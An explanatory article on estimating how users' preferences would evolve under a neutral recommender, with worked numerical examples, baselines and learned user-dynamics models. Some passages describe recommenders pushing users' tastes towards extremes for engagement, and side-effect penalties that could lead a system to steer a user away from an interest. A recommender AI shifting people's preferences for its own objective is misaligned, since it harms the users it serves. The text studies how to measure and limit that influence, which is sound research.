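# Counterfactual models of how user preferences would change under a neutral recommender

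## What is a natural preference trajectory, and why estimate one?

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, songs, articles or products a person sees on an online platform. Someone who joins a video platform in January with a mild interest in politics may watch little but political videos by December, and the recommender may have caused some of that change. A *natural preference trajectory* is the path this person's tastes would have taken over the same months without the recommender's influence. The difference between that path and the one their tastes actually took is how much the recommender changed them.

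Comparing a user's tastes in January and December does not show how much of the change the recommender caused, because tastes would change anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence for this from psychology and economics. Values differ between generations, adolescents care more than adults about novelty and peer approval, and hunger or money trouble can change what a person wants within a day. People also often value a thing more once they have chosen it. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) lists further causes, including income, pregnancy and the season. A before-and-after comparison attributes all these changes to the recommender. It can also understate the recommender's effect. If a user was losing interest in politics and the feed kept that interest alive, her tastes look stable and the recommender seems to have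 had no effect.

### Slates, choices and preferences

Researchers usually model the exchange between user and recommender in steps. At each step t, the recommender shows a set of items, the *slate*, and the user makes a *choice* from it. The *policy* π is the rule that picks each new slate based on the slates and choices so far. The *preference* u_t is what the user values at step t. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents it as a list of numbers that assigns a value to every possible item. A platform's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences, so researchers have to infer u_t.

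To do that they need a *choice model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each choice from the user's preferences and the slate. The usual one is the logit model, which makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to e raised to the item's value. If a slate holds two videos that a user values at 1 and 0, she picks the first with probability e/(e + 1), about 73 percent. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the user can also ignore the slate and find something on her own.

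It is important to distinguish preferences from choices, because a user's choices can change while her preferences stay the same. Suppose a user likes political and other videos equally and picks one video from a slate of ten. She picks a political video 30 percent of the time when the slate has three of them, and 80 percent of the time when it has eight.

Something similar can happen on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, considers a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in some category. The recommender rarely shows that category, so it gets few of the clicks that would correct its estimate. If a temporary campaign shows more of the category and the recommender learns from the resulting clicks, the feed stays different after the campaign ends. The user's later behaviour may change simply because her feed has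 changed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) draws a related distinction between preference shifts and bias in a recommender's training data, since that bias can reinforce itself even when preferences stay the same.

### The induced shift

Write u_t(π) for the user's preference at time t if policy π picks the slates. Let π0 be a *neutral policy*, a comparison policy that stands for the absence of the recommender's influence; a feed that draws items at random from the catalogue is one candidate. The natural trajectory is then u_t(π0) as t runs forward, and the *induced shift* of a policy π at time t is

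E[u_t(π)] − E[u_t(π0)]

where E is the average over users and over the chance element in slates and choices. Both paths start from the same preferences and pass through the same outside events. Changes that would have happened equally under either feed drop out of the difference.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that any claim of influence must specify a baseline. They use a policy of inaction, and count a system as influencing a person if the probabilities of the paths that person's preferences could take differ at all from those under inaction. This is a stricter test than comparing averages. If a feed pushes half its users towards one political pole and half towards the other, the average may not move even though every user did. A study of polarisation should therefore examine the whole spread of u_t, or groups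 of users separately, as well as the induced shift.

Each user experiences only one of the two paths. If she spent the year on the *deployed policy*, the one that real users had and that produced the logs, there is no record of her year under the neutral policy. Chee and colleagues have the same problem when they compare policies: they would need to know how users react to alternatives those users never saw, and offline data do not contain this. In an experiment, researchers can give comparable groups of people different feeds and compare the averages, but each person's other path is still unobserved and has to be estimated with a model.

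In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that a designer who chooses an algorithm also chooses how to influence users, intentionally or not, and that the usual measures of success don't capture this influence. A system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still score well as long as she kept clicking. Estimating the natural trajectory at least provides a way to quantify that influence.

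The natural trajectory is not necessarily a good one for the user. In a simulation with action films, Chee and colleagues let the recommender show only harmless films, while users could find violent or otherwise harmful ones on their own. Users with a random feed ended up choosing a harmful film 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for users whose feed matched their original tastes. The random suggestions were easy to ignore, so users looked for films elsewhere.

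### Why a recommender that looks one click ahead still moves people

A recommender can change users' tastes without planning to or forecasting what those tastes will be. Even a short-sighted (or *myopic*) policy, which picks whatever is most likely to earn the next click rather than maximising clicks over months, can do this. A shift requires only that what people see affects what they like, and that what they click affects what they see next. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the resulting loop, in which users produce data, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations affect users' later behaviour.

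*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models the process for one reader of a news site. Her opinion on an issue lies between −1 and +1, and each headline favours one side or the other. Every headline moves her opinion slightly towards its side, whether or not she clicks, while her original opinion pulls her back. She is more likely to click on headlines she agrees with. The recommender tracks each side's click rate and, 95 percent of the time, shows a headline from the side with the higher rate so far.

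If the reader starts at +0.30, mildly in favour, and the headlines and her original opinion pull equally, her opinion settles at +0.15 on average under random headlines. Under the recommender it settles at either +0.60 or −0.30, each 0.45 away from the random-feed average. Early luck has a large influence on which. If she clicks the first negative headline and skips the first positive one, the recommender switches to mostly negative headlines. These lower her opinion, so she clicks more of them, and the tally now favours the negative side because she has become more likely to click negative headlines.

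The reader's click rate ends up at about 77 percent on the positive path and 64 percent on the negative one, compared with 50 percent under random headlines. Even the recommender with the wrong estimate of her tastes eventually does better than chance, because her tastes changed to match the estimate. An analyst who saw only the clicks would conclude that the estimate had been correct.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, get a similar result with many items. In their simulation, clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changes her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. A recommender that knew her current interests exactly and always served the five items that interested her most soon narrowed both the feed and her top interests to a handful of items, even though it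 did not plan ahead. A second recommender, which planned ahead to maximise long-run clicks by picking the items that reinforce themselves fastest, did this faster. Random recommendations also let interests drift towards extremes, but much more slowly, which is one more reason to compare a recommender with a neutral path rather than with a user whose interests never change.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), a policy trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences into one region, and a myopic policy pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The environment was built to reward such a push, so we can infer little about real platforms from the size of the effect.

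In some cases, optimizing over a longer horizon would even reduce the recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system that optimizes only for the next click keeps recommending clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the later loss and stop.

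### A numerical example

A single number is enough to show how the induced shift works. Let u be the share of a user's interest that goes to political video, and let s be the share of political video in her feed. At each step her interest changes according to

u_{t+1} = u_t + a(m − u_t) + b(s_t − u_t)

with a = 0.05, m = 0.4, b = 0.10 and a starting interest of u_0 = 0.30. An equation of this kind, which states how preferences respond to what a user sees, is a *user dynamics model*.

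The number m is the level her interest would settle at if the feed had no effect on her. It reflects everything outside the recommender, such as her temperament, her friends and events. The strength of the pull towards m is a, and this pull closes 5 percent of the distance at each step. The strength of the pull towards whatever the feed contains is b. If b were 0, nothing the recommender showed her would change her tastes.

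Suppose the deployed feed is 80 percent political, perhaps because political clips earn more clicks than the alternatives, while a neutral feed drawn at random from the catalogue is 30 percent political. Under a constant feed the pulls balance at

u = (a·m + b·s) / (a + b)

which is 0.667 for the deployed feed and 0.333 for the neutral one. The long-run induced shift is the difference, one third. On the way there the two paths look like this:

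| Step | Deployed feed (s = 0.8) | Neutral feed (s = 0.3) | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.305 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.319 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.652 | 0.332 | 0.320 |
| Long run | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

A before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 0.300 to 0.667, or 0.367. This is close to the induced shift of one third only because m happens to be close to where this user started. If an election year raised m to 0.9, the comparison would show a rise of 0.533. For a user whose outside interest in politics was dying away altogether (m = 0), it would show 0.233. The induced shift would still be one third in both cases, because in the long run it equals b/(a + b) times the difference between the feeds, here two thirds of 0.5, and does not depend on m.

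The equation is simple but not unusual. Rossi and colleagues use the same form with different letters, and Chee and colleagues also mix an inherent profile, the item just consumed and the current profile. The equation also doesn't require every user's preferences to move smoothly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows, for an update of the same type, that if a user jumps a little towards one randomly drawn item at a time, the expected step still follows the smooth equation.

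The assumption that b is constant and positive is more questionable. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models people as drifting towards content they see and like but away from content they see and dislike, so more exposure can push a user off a topic. People can also limit a recommender's influence by watching less. In the simulations of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who kept consuming at a fixed rate ended up with opinions close to the recommendations, whereas users who cut back roughly kept their initial opinions.

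### Why the baseline is hard to get

In the example, the values of a, m and b are given. On a real platform, somebody has to estimate them, or their counterparts in a richer model, and three things can go wrong.

The data may not determine the baseline. If every feed in the logs was 80 percent political, several combinations of a, m and b fit the recorded path equally well but predict different paths under a neutral feed. Adding more users with the same kind of feed would not help choose between them.

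The model of the user may be wrong about how people choose or how their tastes change. Preferences can only be inferred through a choice model, so a mistaken assumption about how people choose leads to a mistaken estimate of what they want.

The baseline may also include the system's influence. A user who has spent a long time on the deployed feed has an interest of about 0.667. If an analyst starts from that value to estimate how the user's interest would change under a neutral feed, the estimated path starts with the shift that the deployed feed caused.

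## Which recommendation policy counts as neutral?

The natural trajectory in the numerical example came from a random feed that was 30 percent political, but nothing about the user dictated that choice. Her tastes would have developed differently if she had used a chronological feed or last year's version of the recommender, or if she had deleted the app. We can't say how her tastes would have changed "naturally" without specifying what she would have seen instead.

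In the table below, the user and the deployed feed stay the same (80 percent political, with a long-run interest of 0.667), and only the comparison policy changes. The feed shares are illustrative.

| Comparison | Political share of the feed | Long-run interest | Shift due to the deployed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged initial preferences | – | 0.300 | 0.367 |
| Random slates | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
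| No feed (b = 0) | – | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Chronological feed | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| Previous policy | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Popularity ranking | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.067 |

The largest estimate is more than five times the smallest, and researchers have not agreed on which comparison to use. Studies of how social media algorithms amplify content have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that the most common comparison in those studies is probably a reverse-chronological feed, but that other studies use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

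### Unchanged preferences

The simplest assumption is that the user would have kept the tastes she had when she joined. It requires only an estimate of her starting preferences, but it is not really a policy, since no feed is guaranteed to keep her tastes fixed. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use this assumption as one of their two baselines and call it "very crude".

This is the before-and-after comparison again, with the same flaw. Even if the feed had no effect on the user (b = 0), her interest would rise from 0.300 to 0.400, and the comparison would count that 0.100 rise as the recommender's effect.

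The error matters less over short periods. With b back at 0.10, the shift after one step is 0.055 measured against her initial preferences and 0.050 measured against random slates. For a study of a single evening's viewing, unchanged preferences may be a good enough baseline.

### Random slates and the omniscient user

The main baseline in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues starts from an idealized "omniscient" user who can directly access and process all content. Her preferences would still change, but she would have full control over how they develop because she wouldn't be limited to a small, biased slate of recommendations.

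Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the paper uses random slates as a stand-in. The argument is that a random policy has no agency, since it does not respond to what the user has clicked and cannot favour some content in a way that gives her a false idea of what is available.

Users in the paper's simulation expect future slates to exaggerate the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy. The share they expect for each type of content is proportional to the cube of its current share. If there were only two types of content, a slate that is 80 percent political would lead a user to expect 98 percent politics. But if all types have equal shares, cubing them changes nothing. The simulated catalogue has equal shares of every type, and the random policy shows exactly that mix at every step, so its users keep an accurate picture of the catalogue.

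This is a favourable case for random slates. If the catalogue were 30 percent political and 70 percent other, then by the same rule, users with a perfectly representative feed would come to expect only 7 percent politics. They would end up with a distorted view of what is available even though the policy has no agency.

A random feed on a real platform would be even further from the ideal. The simulated policy presents the whole mix at once, while a real one might fill ten slots from a catalogue of millions. A user interested in medieval music would find the few dozen good videos about it if she were omniscient, but on a random feed she might go years without seeing one, and her interest could fade. So a random feed also narrows what people can attend to, though without regard to who they are.

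Small random slates also vary a lot. If 30 percent of a catalogue is political, about 15 percent of ten-item slates contain at most one political video, and another 15 percent contain five or more. If clicking on something makes people like it more, these chance differences can have lasting effects. Jiang and colleagues found that interests can drift towards extremes even under random recommendations. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) also saw preferences drift under a completely random policy. Their simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so any feed changes their preferences.

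Real users might not keep using a random feed. In the 2022 simulation, users must pick an item from every slate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. A real person whose feed consists mostly of videos she doesn't care about, some in languages she doesn't speak, may well close the app. Her preferences would then develop as they would with no feed, so a trajectory that assumes she keeps watching would rarely occur. Running the random feed on real users would not fully solve this, because the people who stayed would be an unusual group.

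Finally, the effect of a random policy depends on the catalogue it draws from and how it draws. If 60 percent of the catalogue were political, random slates would take the user in the example to 0.533. The shift due to the deployed feed would drop from 0.333 to 0.133, although neither she nor the deployed feed had changed. Now suppose politics is one of ten topics and accounts for 30 percent of all videos. Drawing videos directly gives a feed that is 30 percent political, but drawing a topic first and then a video from that topic gives one that is 10 percent political. Measured against that second feed, the shift is 0.467. The 2022 simulation avoids this problem because its content types are equally common. Real catalogues are uneven, partly because creators produce more of what the deployed recommender promotes.

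Random slates still have two practical advantages. A platform can run them, at least for a small group of users, and another researcher who has the catalogue and the sampling rule can reproduce the policy exactly.

### No recommender at all

Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest thinking of random slates as an approximation to having no recommender. In the example, however, the user ends at 0.333 with random slates and at 0.400 with no feed. The random feed contains less politics than she would be drawn to on her own, so it lowers her interest.

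The 2024 paper defines its baseline directly in terms of the recommender's absence. Carroll and colleagues describe a person at time t by a cognitive state θ_t, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state comes with its own reward function, a rule that scores what happens. The *inaction policy* π_noop always takes a "no-operation" action. The *natural reward evolution* is then the probability distribution

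P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

over the sequences of states that she could go through in H steps if the system did nothing.

In the paper's toy examples, doing nothing has a clear meaning. In one, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone, in which case he returns to his natural state. A recommender has no such obvious option, because something has to appear when a user opens the app. Inaction could mean an empty page, yesterday's recommendations left in place, an app with search and subscriptions but no feed, or a world in which the platform doesn't exist. Each would affect the user differently.

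Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an inaction policy exists and that it is difficult to specify in practice. They argue that the concept is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be especially careful about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, which is meant to show that various objectives for AI systems can fail even when all the relevant facts are known, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs a baseline for an actual feed.

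The 2024 paper also considers a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Such a system might change people in ways that inaction would not, which the paper counts as influence. By that standard, the random slates behind the 2022 paper's "natural" trajectory may also influence users.

Researchers can approximate the no-platform version by paying people to stay off a platform for a while. But this removes much more than the recommender, since people also lose their friends' posts and the comments, and they spend the freed time on something else. The figure of 0.400 depends on the assumption that this replacement has no effect on the user's interest in politics. If she switched to a rival app whose feed was also 80 percent political and affected her just as strongly, she would end up at 0.667 anyway, and the estimated shift would be zero. Her friends would also still be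 on the original platform, and their tastes partly determine m, so the experiment can't reproduce a world in which nobody had ever used the platform.

### Feeds that platforms already run

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without using the platform's predictions about what she will click on. The feed still reflects her decisions about whom to follow and any recommendations that led to those decisions. It also favours accounts that post a lot. If she follows ten accounts, and the two political ones post four times as often as the others, half of her feed will be political, as shown in the table.

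Platforms can run chronological feeds easily, many users already know them, and researchers have tested them in field trials. But they only make sense where people follow accounts. A film service or an online shop could list its newest items first, but few people would consider this the natural way to browse either.

A popularity ranking shows everyone the items with the most clicks. This removes personalisation but still selects by clicks, so it pushes people towards the tastes of the majority. In the example, the ranking is already 70 percent political because political clips do well across the platform. The remaining shift of 0.067 is therefore the effect of personalisation, not of the recommender as a whole. If the click counts come from users of the deployed feed, they also reflect some of that feed's influence.

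Companies usually test an update against the previous policy, which is the easiest comparison to run. This comparison doesn't measure any influence that the old and new versions share. That is fine for deciding whether to release the update, but it can hide a large change that happens gradually. For example, a platform might go from a 30 percent political feed to an 80 percent one in ten updates of five percentage points each. Each test would show a long-run shift of 0.033, which is easy to dismiss, but the total shift would be 0.333.

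### When should the neutral path start?

An analyst also has to decide where the neutral path begins and how to calculate it. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as a "delicate" part of a system's environment because it is hard to specify which preferences would be good, and deliberate action could easily harm them. They want to train recommenders that have no incentive to manipulate preferences, which requires an estimate of how preferences would develop by default. They propose three ways to get this estimate.

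With a *policy baseline*, the designer chooses a trustworthy default policy and simulates how preferences would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled approach, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. With a *state baseline*, the designer instead writes a rule for how preferences change from one step to the next, which works if we know how preferences usually develop. With a *fixed-state baseline*, the designer holds preferences at a recorded value, such as the initial one. This works if preferences can be measured and would not have changed much.

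All three are already in the table. Random slates are a policy baseline, and unchanged preferences are a fixed-state baseline. The no-feed row is a state baseline, because its rule, u_{t+1} = u_t + a(m − u_t), has no term for a feed. But someone would have to estimate a and m from people who were seeing some feed, so they would still have to choose a neutral policy.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their policy baseline showed articles uniformly at random, their state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step, and their fixed-state baseline used the initial preferences. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline reduced it marginally more than the others.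 These results come from one simulation that measured drift as the distance from users' starting preferences, which is itself a fixed-state comparison, so they don't show that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

Research on side effects faces a similar choice. This field studies how to stop an AI system from disrupting its surroundings while it carries out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the actual state of the world with three alternatives:

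- the *starting state*, before the system did anything;
- the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing since the start;
- the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would follow if the system had acted as it did until now and then did nothing for one step.

A system that has to stay close to the starting state has an incentive to prevent changes that other people make. In one example, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it. The inaction baseline avoids this, but it can lead a system to undo its own work. A system that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may afterwards put the vase back and let it break, because it would have broken without the system. Similarly, if a user discovered through her feed that she loves astronomy, and would never have found this out under the neutral policy,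 a recommender penalized for leaving the neutral path would have an incentive to steer her away from astronomy.

The stepwise baseline removes this reason by starting again from the user's current state, but this means it ignores past influence. In the numerical example, one more step on the deployed feed always leaves the user's interest b(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 higher than a step on a random feed would, even after her interest has settled at 0.667. At that point the deployed feed only keeps her interest steady, while a random feed would let it fall.

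If the platform now switches to random slates, the stepwise difference drops to zero at once, but her interest is still 0.333 higher than it would have been on the neutral path. This gap shrinks by 15 percent per step, so it is still 0.148 after five steps. The stepwise baseline is therefore suitable for judging what a feed is doing now, but measuring how much a recommender has changed a person requires a path that starts before the first exposure. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues is closer to the stepwise one because it starts from the current state at each decision.

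### Reporting several baselines

Each comparison answers a different question, so it makes sense to report more than one. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if shown random slates. They add up how much she values the items she chose under a policy, using the preferences she developed under that policy, and subtract how much she would value them with the baseline preferences. A larger result means the policy has moved her preferences further from the baseline.

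In the paper's simulation, the policy that looks only one click ahead has a distance of 3.72 from initial preferences and 3.70 from preferences under random slates. For the policy that maximises long-run engagement, the distances are 7.57 and 8.58, so it comes out as more intrusive on both baselines. Preferences are points on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. With random slates they tend to drift towards 80 degrees, while the long-run policy drives them towards 270. The long-run policy's second distance is larger because it includes the drift in the other direction, which a comparison with initial preferences misses.

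The choice of baseline can change even the sign of the measured effect. The deployed feed raises the user's interest in politics in all six rows of the table, but a milder feed that was 40 percent political would leave her interest at 0.400. That is 0.100 above her initial interest, 0.067 above the random-slate path, the same as with no feed, and 0.067 below the chronological feed. Depending on the baseline, someone could truthfully say that this feed increases her interest in politics, has no effect on it or reduces it.

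The chronological feed leaves the user 0.133 higher than random slates do, because of the accounts she follows and how often they post. The deployed feed adds another 0.200. Reporting only the total of 0.333 hides how much of it is due to the ranking.

We don't need a neutral baseline to find out which of two policies leads to more interest in politics on average, because the baseline cancels out when we subtract one outcome from the other. We do need one to find out which policy influences people *more*, and the answer depends on the baseline we choose. For example, a feed that is 20 percent political leaves the user's interest in politics at 0.267. Relative to random slates, this feed shifts her interest by 0.067, compared with 0.333 for the deployed feed. Relative to the chronological feed, both shift it by 0.200, in opposite directions.

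## How is the natural trajectory estimated from interaction logs?

A neutral policy determines what the user would have seen, but not how she would have responded to it. To estimate u_t(π0) from the logs, an analyst therefore needs a user dynamics model that can be run with the neutral feed in place of the deployed one. The analyst can write its rules by hand or learn them from the logs. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed learning them. They report that all the earlier work on preference shifts they knew of had assumed the rules.

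### Rules written by hand

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three findings from psychology into rules for how preferences change. Below, v_t is the item a user sees at step t and u_t is her preference at that step, both written as lists of numbers.

*Mere exposure* is people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. The rule moves preferences a fixed fraction γ of the way towards every item shown:

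u_{t+1} = u_t + γ(v_t − u_t)

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency for satisfaction to return to its usual level. Here preferences move towards a fixed personal baseline ū, whatever the feed contains:

u_{t+1} = u_t + γ(ū − u_t)

*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat what turned out well. Preferences move towards an item that was better than the user had come to expect and towards its opposite if it was worse, and they move further when the surprise is bigger.

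The example with the 80 percent political feed combined two of these effects, hedonic adaptation (with strength a) and mere exposure (with strength b).

Each rule implies a different natural trajectory. With mere exposure alone, the preferences of a user on a random feed end up fluctuating around the average of the catalogue, whatever she liked at the start. With hedonic adaptation alone, her preferences return to ū on any feed, so no recommender has a lasting effect on them. Operant conditioning can produce cycles. In the simulations, a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating makes the user like that item more and more until her expectations catch up. After a slight disappointment, she loses interest until something else surprises her. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature, so they consider it particularly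 important to test this rule on a real platform.

We can't tell from the reviewed experiments which rule to use, because they found opposite effects that are probably both real. In one, people's rating of a product's shape rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each additional viewing. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the 10-second and 60-second marks.

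Even with the right rules, someone has to choose their strengths. When Curmei and colleagues combine mere exposure with hedonic adaptation, they set the strengths to 0.10 and 0.01. Using these numbers in the earlier example raises the long-run induced shift from 0.333 to 0.455, although the feeds are the same. They don't claim that their formulas fit data from real recommenders, and they leave estimating them to future work.

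The simulation by Jiang and colleagues, in which interest changes by a fixed amount δ after a click and by −δ otherwise, is even more sensitive to the rule. If a user clicks an item with probability p when she sees it, her interest changes by δ(2p − 1) on average. With a positive δ, her interest tends to grow in items she clicks more than half the time and fall in items she clicks less often. This explains why interests in the simulation could drift towards extremes even on a random feed. With a negative δ, each click lowers her interest and each item she skips gains interest, so she tends to return to indifference. Jiang and colleagues draw δ for each item at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so the kind of natural path an item gets is random. They acknowledge that we typically don't know how interests change in the real world. Curmei and colleagues add that it isn't plausible for a model to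 let interest in a topic grow without limit.

A simulation can also assume that users' preferences never change, as in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). The simulated users multiply the value they expect from an item by a factor that depends on its position in the list, so the tenth item scores only 16 percent as high as an equally good item at the top. The recommender therefore affects what users choose, and in the simulations, repeated retraining makes their behaviour more alike without making them better off. But because their preferences are fixed, the natural trajectory is flat and the induced shift is zero for every policy.

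Hand-written rules make it clear which assumption leads to which result, and they remain common. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, for example, measures drift from a fixed "innate" opinion. However, the natural trajectory in such a model comes entirely from its author's assumptions, so it isn't evidence about the users of a particular platform.

### Learning the rules from choices

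Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from a hidden state z_t, which contains the user's preferences u_t and anything else that affects her future behaviour, such as what she expects the feed to show her. Her next state depends on her current state and on the slate:

P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t)

This is a *hidden Markov model*, a standard tool that uses visible effects to track something we can't observe. It is "non-homogeneous" because the probabilities of moving from one state to another change as the recommender changes the slates.

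If an analyst knew these probabilities, she could calculate the best possible estimate. She would begin by assigning a probability to every state the user might be in. After each choice, she would raise the probability of the states that made that choice likely, then use the transition probabilities to calculate how likely each state is at the next step. To forecast the user's preferences under a new policy, she would repeat the transition calculation with slates from that policy.

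Nobody knows the transition probabilities of real users, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to do the whole calculation. The network is a tiny two-layer transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It takes the sequence of slates and choices up to time t and outputs a *belief* about the user's next preference, meaning a probability distribution over the possible values of u_{t+1}.

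Training a network normally requires correct answers to compare its outputs with, and the logs contain no preferences. Carroll and colleagues solve this by connecting the belief to something the logs do contain. They assume a logit choice model and keep it fixed during training. For every possible preference u, the choice model gives the probability of each choice from the next slate, and the belief says how much weight that preference should get:

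P(x_{t+1} | s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = Σ_u P(x_{t+1} | u, s_{t+1}) · P(u | s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})

For example, suppose the network assigns a 70 percent probability that a user values political videos at 1 and all others at 0, and a 30 percent probability that she has the opposite tastes. The next slate is 80 percent political. The choice model multiplies the share of each type of content by e raised to its value, so she would pick a political video with probability 0.8e/(0.8e + 0.2), or 92 percent, in the first case and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2e), or 60 percent, in the second. Averaging these with the network's 70 and 30 percent weights gives an 82 percent chance that she picks a political video.

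The logs show what she picked. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave her choice, which is 0.20 if she picked a political video and 1.71 if she didn't. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all users and steps.

The network learns how preferences change because it has to predict choices after many different histories. Suppose users who have just seen five political slates pick more political videos from a mixed slate than similar users who have just seen five slates of sport. To predict both groups well, the network must output a belief about users' preferences that changes with what they have seen. Nobody has to specify a rule such as the mere-exposure effect.

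Carroll and colleagues fix the choice model rather than learn it. They considered an existing algorithm that learns both parts of a hidden Markov model together, but they argue that it would require them to know the size of the hidden state and to restrict how it can change. They could also drop preferences and predict only behaviour, but then the model would no longer separate what people want from what the slate offers them. Fixing the choice model still requires much weaker assumptions than writing the entire user model by hand.

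Different beliefs can also lead to the same prediction. In the example, if we were certain that a user values political videos just 0.13 more than others, we would predict an 82 percent chance of a political pick from the 80 percent slate, the same as under the mixed belief. A slate that is 30 percent political helps to tell the two beliefs apart, because the predicted chance is 33 percent under the certain belief and 42 percent under the mixed one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but in their simulation it was enough to restrict the belief to a mixture of four bell-shaped curves.

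### Simulating the neutral feed

After training the network, the analyst can use it to simulate how a user would respond to a policy π′, such as showing random slates.

1. The analyst supplies the user's slates and choices up to time T, the new policy, a final time H and the number N of futures to simulate.
2. If the user has no history, the new policy draws an opening slate. The network's belief about new users in general then provides the probabilities for an opening choice, and the computer draws one.
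3. From the history so far, the network produces a belief about the next preference.
4. The new policy picks the next slate, using the same history.
5. The choice model combines the belief with the slate, and the computer draws one choice from the resulting probabilities.
6. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to step 3, until it reaches time H.
7. After N such rollouts, the analyst averages the beliefs at each time step.

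The published pseudocode differs slightly from the steps above. It calculates the choice probabilities before drawing the slate, but in the paper's notation these probabilities depend on the slate, so step 4 must come before step 5. It also draws the first slate and choice only once for all N futures, but estimating the trajectory of a whole population requires a new draw for each simulated user.

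The network updates its belief using simulated choices, but these choices add no information overall. For example, the user from before has a 70 percent probability of being a politics fan. If her random slate is 30 percent political, she picks a political video in 42 percent of the simulated futures, and in those the probability that she is a fan rises to 90 percent. In the others it falls to 56 percent, so the average is still 70 percent. Generating each future amounts to guessing which kind of user she is and then simulating that user. With a well-trained network, the average belief changes only if the network has learned that such slates change preferences.

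The simulated histories can differ a lot from the ones in the training data, and the network then has to extrapolate. Any mistake also enters the history and affects later steps. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different policies will limit these errors, since real platforms have usually tried many.

If we begin with a real user's history, we get a *forward estimate* of how her preferences would develop from now on. The deployed feed may already have changed the preferences we start from.

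### Going back to the user's first day

A *retrospective estimate* describes how the same user would have developed if she had used the neutral feed from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues describe a method for this in an appendix. If the transition probabilities were known, the analyst would infer the user's state at time 0 from everything she did later, then run the model forward from that state under the neutral policy. Otherwise, the method needs two more networks.

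One network estimates the user's initial preferences. It takes all her slates and choices except the first and outputs a belief about u_0. As before, the choice model converts this belief into choice probabilities, and training compares these with the choice she made from her first slate. The network can't use that choice as an input, because it is the answer it has to predict. The analyst adds it back afterwards with Bayes' rule:

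P(u_0 | all slates and choices) ∝ P(x_0 | u_0, s_0) · P(u_0 | later slates and choices)

Suppose a user's later behaviour suggests a 70 percent probability that she was already a politics fan when she joined. But her first slate was 80 percent political, and she picked one of the few non-political videos. A fan would make that choice 8 percent of the time and a user with the opposite tastes 40 percent of the time, so the probability that she started as a fan falls to 33 percent. The formula is approximate because it ignores the possibility that the first slate changed the preferences behind her later choices.

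The other network predicts how preferences develop, given the belief about u_0 and the slates and choices so far. The logs cover each user only on the deployed feed, so Carroll and colleagues train the network to reconstruct the path she took there. To estimate the natural trajectory, the analyst keeps the belief about u_0, deletes the rest of the user's history and runs the rollout procedure from time 0 with the neutral policy.

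This method loses some information even if both networks work well. It recovers the user's initial preferences but not the rest of her hidden state, so two people who began with the same preferences but different expectations of the feed would get the same prediction.

Training might also teach the second network to use the belief about u_0 as a hint about what happened later on the deployed feed, because that belief is partly based on the later choices the network has to reconstruct. The hint would be misleading in a simulation of the neutral feed, where those events never happen.

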